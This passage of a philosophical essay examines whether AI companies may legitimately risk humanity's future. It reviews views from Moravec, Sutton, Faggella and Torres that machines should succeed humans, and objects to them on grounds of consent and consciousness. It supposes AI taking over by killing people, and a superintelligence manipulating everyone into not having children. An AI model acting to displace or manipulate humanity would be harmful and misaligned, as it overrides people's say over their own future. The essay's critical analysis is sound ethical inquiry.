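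A careful AI company could claim the same limited authority to keep a dangerous technology out of worse hands. It would have to show that the danger from rivals was real, that it was safer than they were, and that its own work didn't add to the danger. The industry's history is discouraging on the last point. According to Häggström, the founders of DeepMind set out to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit, people who distrusted DeepMind founded OpenAI, and people who distrusted OpenAI founded Anthropic and later xAI. The founders may all have been sincere, but their decisions increased the number of competing companies from one to four.

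OpenAI's pauses, its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, and its willingness to let METR and Redwood examine its systems are evidence of care. But a company cannot easily judge how careful it is. When OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic said that its own safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. Neither company had to satisfy the people whose lives were at stake. Even if a company really is the safest, that shows only that it should be the one to build superintelligence if somebody must. It still has to explain why anyone must, because it is racing to build something new rather than taking control of something already under way.

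### "Governments permit it"

Finally, the companies can point out that their work is legal. Permission from an elected government can give people authority they would otherwise lack. A licence allows a surgeon to operate, and a regulator's approval allows a power company to run a reactor.

The American government has given AI companies something much vaguer than a licence. Its framework for examining advanced models before their release is voluntary, and in August the White House said it had no plans to publish the details (Fortune, 2026). The following month, a group of advocates asked Trump to make the framework public (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Germany's Constitutional Court wanted parliament to debate emission limits in public, and the framework can't be debated that way while it is secret.

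The September accord doesn't give AI companies the public's consent to go on building. When reporters asked about it, Trump praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing" (ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*). A company that cites the government's permission is therefore relying on a government that has left the decision to the companies. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn their commitments into law over time. Such a law would give the public some control over how carefully companies build, but it still wouldn't be a decision to let them risk everyone's life.

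Some members of Congress want the government to stop tolerating the development of advanced AI. After Wang's warning in November, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in that development and a ban on superintelligence. If Congress passed a ban, American companies could no longer defend their work by saying that the government tolerates it. They would have a much better defence to offer, at least to Americans who could vote, if Congress debated the matter and voted to let them continue.

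## Proposals to let AI replace humanity

AI companies and their critics mostly argue about how likely AI is to end humanity and what to do about it. But a few people who build AI or write about it think that humanity may rightly give way to machines. Their view can involve three separate claims: that AI will replace people, that this would be good, and that someone may bring it about. A person can predict the replacement without welcoming it, and even if it would be good, that alone wouldn't entitle anyone to cause it.

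### Machines as descendants

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to become as complex as people within a century and then to surpass them, until humanity's "own artificial progeny" had taken its place. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he compared the best robots of the time to simple invertebrates and predicted that robots would learn like mammals within about fifty years.

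Moravec thought people should be pleased. According to Blackwell's synopsis of his later book *Robot*, he called intelligent machines "children of our minds" because they would grow from people, learn their skills, and share their goals and values. People would first live comfortably off an automated economy, and many would eventually copy their minds into computers. In an exchange quoted by Elon University, an interviewer suggested that this meant humanity's demise. Moravec answered that the robots would be "a continuation of us" and would no more mean humanity's extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents.

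Comparing AI to children explains why someone might be glad to have such successors, but it doesn't show that anyone may impose them on others. Children outlive their parents without killing them or stopping the neighbours from having children, whereas machines that took over the world could kill the people alive today and prevent them from having more children.

Richard Sutton, whom the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calls a founding father of reinforcement learning, relies more on the first claim. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) suggests seeing AI as an "inevitable next big step" in the universe's history. If it is, he thinks people should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

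Something can be inevitable without being good. Death has been inevitable for everyone so far, and few people think that makes it good. Even if somebody will eventually build humanity's successors, no particular company is bound to do so this decade, so a company that chooses to still has to justify its decision.

Sutton also opposes "centralized control" based on fear and prefers "decentralized cooperation". BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* describes such cooperation as people or machines pursuing different goals to their mutual benefit. By that standard, replacing people who object would be hard to defend, since they would be unlikely to benefit from it.

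Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research firm, comes closest to the third claim. He wants humanity to create a "worthy successor". TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes his definition, an entity that surpasses the whole human race in intelligence, capability, capacity to survive and "(subsequently) moral value". His podcast is about how people should "define and create" one, according to *Blooming the Space of Intelligence and Value*. He seems to think some powerful AIs would be unacceptable successors, since he and the writer Robert Wright (2026) discussed which kinds of succession to avoid.

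In 2025, Faggella held a symposium on the subject for about 100 people in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Today's General Counsel's *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity’s Future* (2025), the symposium started from the idea that AI might one day far surpass people in both intelligence and morality, and that it ought then to direct what happens to life on this planet.

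The word "subsequently" in Faggella's definition suggests that moral value follows from capability, intelligence and the ability to survive, but people don't usually judge each other that way. A surgeon's life may be more useful than her patient's, yet most people think the two matter equally. Even if a successor did matter more, that wouldn't entitle it to take humanity's place, just as a family of six isn't entitled to evict a widow from her large house merely because they might get far more from it than she does.

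### Why replacement might not be a loss

A better argument for accepting AI successors starts from what people hope will survive.

1. Human extinction would be a loss because worthwhile lives and projects would come to an end.
2. Machines could one day have worthwhile lives and carry on those projects.
3. If they did, those lives and projects would continue after the last human died.
4. Therefore, the end of the human species need not be a loss.

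A comparison with evolution gives this argument some support. If people's descendants slowly evolved into a different species over a million years, few people would call that a catastrophe as long as those descendants lived well. Anyone who accepts this but objects to machine successors has to explain why it matters that they are machines.

The argument also fits some of the reasons philosophers give for wanting humanity to continue. Knutzen, for example, doesn't mind which people complete the work of science, and a machine that understood a unified theory of physical forces might complete that work as well as a person could.

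Letting AI replace humanity fits less well with Frick's view that humanity is valuable in itself. A man who loves the Welsh language won't feel much better about its disappearance if he learns that everyone in Wales speaks excellent English, because he values the language itself as well as the conversations people have in it. Someone can value humanity in the same way without thinking that machine lives are worthless.

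Whether such a replacement would count as extinction depends on the definition. In Salon (2023), Torres defines terminal extinction as the human species dying out for ever, and final extinction as it dying out for ever and leaving no successors. Normative extinction happens if there are successors but they lack some important attribute. Replacing people with conscious machines would be terminal but not final extinction. If the machines felt nothing, many people would call it normative extinction as well.

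Other definitions of humanity are broad enough to include machines. Bostrom has defined it as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would include an AI system that had killed every person. Under this definition, a company could keep a promise to prevent human extinction even if everyone died, as long as AI survived. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns argues that what people take humanity to mean depends on what they value about humans. Public support for "preserving humanity" is therefore poor evidence that people would accept being replaced by machines, because most supporters probably have human beings in mind.

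### Consciousness and inherited values

The second premise assumes that machines could be conscious, since a life can't be good for a being that doesn't experience it. The cosmologist Martin Rees treats consciousness as a condition for stepping aside in an interview that Faggella titled *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. But consciousness wouldn't be enough for the argument, because a conscious machine could be miserable. It also wouldn't create an obvious duty to step aside. Elephants are conscious, which gives people reason to treat them well and leave them room to live, but not to give up the planet to them.

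There is also no agreed way to tell whether a machine is conscious. A system that has learned from human writing might convincingly claim to be happy while feeling nothing. If such systems replaced people, nobody would be left to discover that the systems felt nothing.

This is a strong reason to wait, even for someone who cares only about how much good the future contains. If a machine civilisation would last a million years, a century's delay to find out whether the machines were conscious would use up one ten-thousandth of that time, whereas replacing people with unconscious machines could leave the whole million years without value.

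Proponents also disagree about what machines would inherit. Moravec thought they would share people's goals and values, which is much of what makes them seem like children. Sutton expects future AI to learn from its own experience instead of from human data. He may be right that this will make AI more powerful, but learning this way gives less reason to expect machines to care about what people care about. Human children also learn from experience and reject some of their parents' values, but they start with much the same needs and feelings as their parents.

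If machines did inherit human values, somebody would have to choose which ones. People disagree about religion, freedom, the family and much else, and a few developers currently make most of the decisions about how AI systems behave. A civilisation built on those decisions might carry on the projects of a small group and nothing that mattered to other people, such as a Catholic farmer in Peru or a Buddhist nun in Thailand.

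The philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggested an alternative in an interview with Faggella, *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*. As its title indicates, the successor would be a civilisation made wiser with the help of AI. This seems more modest than choosing a machine to replace people, because people could still belong to a wiser civilisation and help decide what comes next.

### Going extinct and being extinct

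Torres distinguishes between going extinct, the process of dying out, and being extinct, the condition that follows. This resembles the difference between dying and being dead. A person can dread a painful death without minding the thought of no longer existing, or can mind both.

Torres sorts views about extinction into three groups by how they judge going extinct and being extinct. On an equivalence view, extinction is bad only to the extent that going extinct causes suffering or cuts lives short. On a further-loss view, being extinct is also bad, because of what would no longer exist. Pro-extinctionists think that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, though most of them condemn killing people to achieve it. The table applies these views to two ways in which machines might replace people.

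| View | Machines kill everyone, then flourish | Everyone freely stops having children, and machines flourish |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Very bad, because of the suffering and deaths | Not bad |
| Further-loss | Very bad, and worse if the machines fail to carry on what matters | Bad only if the machines fail to carry on what matters |
| Pro-extinctionist | Very bad while it happens, but better afterwards | An improvement, unless the machines suffer in people's place |

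The argument for machine successors is that the world after humanity might still be good, which concerns only the state of being extinct and not the process of going extinct. Torres, who holds an equivalence view with some qualifications, thinks the horror of a violent takeover would lie in the suffering and early deaths of more than eight billion people, and that the machines' happiness afterwards would not reduce it.

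Torres adds that going extinct could cause suffering that other disasters don't. In hard times, people comfort each other by saying that it isn't the end of the world, and they would lose that comfort if humanity were ending. Having successors might console them a little, as the dying sometimes take comfort in the people they leave behind, but much less if the successors were killing them.

A peaceful replacement is harder for equivalence theorists to condemn. Torres imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone that having children is wrong, so that humanity dies out over about 120 years. Torres thinks equivalence theorists would presumably have no objection if the superintelligence used good arguments and nobody was coerced.

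But the superintelligence in this example is also extraordinarily good at social manipulation. If it could have persuaded people of the opposite just as easily, their agreement would be little evidence that they had good reason to die out. Their agreement would count as consent only if they could check the superintelligence's arguments without relying on it.

### How many people want this

In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) thinks support for replacing humanity is widespread among people who influence AI. Torres cites an interview in which the investor Peter Thiel hesitated when asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Torres also argues that people who only predict a future run by digital beings differ little in practice from those who want AI to replace humanity. Torres expects the digital beings in such a future to push biological people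 aside and eventually eliminate them.

This goes too far if it treats a forecast as a wish. Someone could predict that digital beings will dominate the future and spend their life trying to prevent it. But Torres has a good point about the people building the technology. A developer who sincerely expects his work to lead to humanity's replacement is knowingly adding a real risk of it, so he is making a decision that could end humanity, whether or not he welcomes that result.

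Critics think Torres groups too many people together. Torres's acronym TESCREAL covers a group of movements that includes transhumanism and effective altruism. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* says Torres has found little evidence of these movements' members carrying the relevant thought experiments through to their conclusions. In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, Murilo Vilaça (2026) makes a similar complaint about a 2025 article by Torres in the Canadian Journal of Bioethics. He objects that Torres represents transhumanists with only two texts by Bostrom, and that calling opponents "digital eugenicists" discredits them without answering their arguments.

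Vilaça has a personal interest in the second complaint because Torres applied the label to a 2024 paper that Vilaça wrote with Andrea Lavazza. Lavazza and Vilaça assumed that human extinction was already imminent and irreversible, and argued that creating silicon-based successors that preserved some of humanity's value would then be better than doing nothing. They did not recommend that machines replace people who could otherwise survive.

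Their case also raises far fewer problems about standing. If an unstoppable asteroid were going to kill everyone next year, people who built conscious machines that could survive the impact would not be deciding whether humanity should end, and they would take nobody's future away. They would still owe something to the machines, which would have a complaint if they were created only to suffer.

### Whether anyone may bring it about

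Most proposals for AI successors do not assume that humanity is doomed anyway, so their supporters have to justify replacing humanity to people who might otherwise have survived, and perhaps to the dead.

Machines might fulfil some ancestors' wishes better than others'. A physicist who ruined her health working on a theory might be content for a machine to finish it. Dmitry Ivanov starved to protect a collection of rice, which machines wouldn't need for food. On Kaczmarek and Beard's account, though, what matters is how much good his sacrifice makes possible, and the rice may have fed some of the people whose descendants build the machines. The philosopher Günther Anders feared that extinction would bring the dead a "second death", because nobody would remember them. Machines could prevent that if they had good records and used them to remember the dead.

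Conscious successors would weaken the objection on behalf of the dead, perhaps considerably, but not the objection of living people who reject replacement. Happy machines don't compensate a woman who wants grandchildren, or who simply doesn't want her people to disappear. If developers release a system that makes it impossible for human life to continue, they wrong her even if nobody dies early, because she loses her say over her own future and her family's. This is true even if the machines have better lives than her grandchildren would have had.

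A gradual and truly voluntary transition would avoid this complaint. Some people might copy their minds into computers, others might choose not to have children, and the rest could go on as before. But then machines would probably share the world with people rather than replace them. Estimates of the smallest human population that could sustain itself range from about 150 to 40,000 people. Even at the higher figure, humanity could survive if one person in 200,000 refused to join in, provided that those who refused could find each other and had somewhere to live.

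A slow decline in population also gives people time to change their minds. If each generation were two thirds the size of the one before, eight billion people would become about 40,000 after 30 generations, or roughly 900 years. Any of those generations could decide to have more children, as long as machines had not taken control of the land and food they needed.

That condition may be difficult to meet. Each step towards relying on machines might be voluntary even if nobody chose the result. A company that keeps human managers may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government that refuses to let AI run its army may feel threatened by a neighbour that does. By the time most people objected, they might depend on machines for everything. A slow transition gives living people more chances to object than a sudden takeover would, but their objections may have no effect.

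Faggella's project is harder to justify if a few developers carry it out. They would be choosing humanity's successors for everyone, including people who want human successors or none at all. Agreement among the developers could not authorise this, just as it could not authorise any other risk they impose on people who have not consented.

The developers also could not get permission afterwards by asking the machines. Conscious machines would have interests, so under the all-affected principle they would have a claim to a say in decisions about the future. But software is easy to copy, so a developer could make nine billion copies of a machine that favoured replacement and outvote all eight billion people alive. The machines' votes might be sincere, and the machines might deserve a say in much of what happened next, but their votes could not give the developer the authority to have created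 that majority.
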